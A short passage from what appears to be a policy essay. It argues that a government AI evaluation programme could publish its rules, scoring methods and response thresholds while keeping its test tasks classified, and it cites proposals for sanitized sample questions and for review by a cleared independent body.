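Most arguments for secrecy concern the tasks and the flaws that models find. They give much weaker reasons to hide which models the programme covers, what kinds of ability it measures, how evaluators score the results, or what happens when a model does alarmingly well. The White House could publish those rules and keep the tasks classified. Reed and colleagues suggest that even a developer with a private test can release one sample question, with dangerous details removed, without spoiling the rest. For anything that must stay secret, the government could follow STREAM's advice to developers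 and let an independent body with security clearance inspect the tests and publish its opinion of them.
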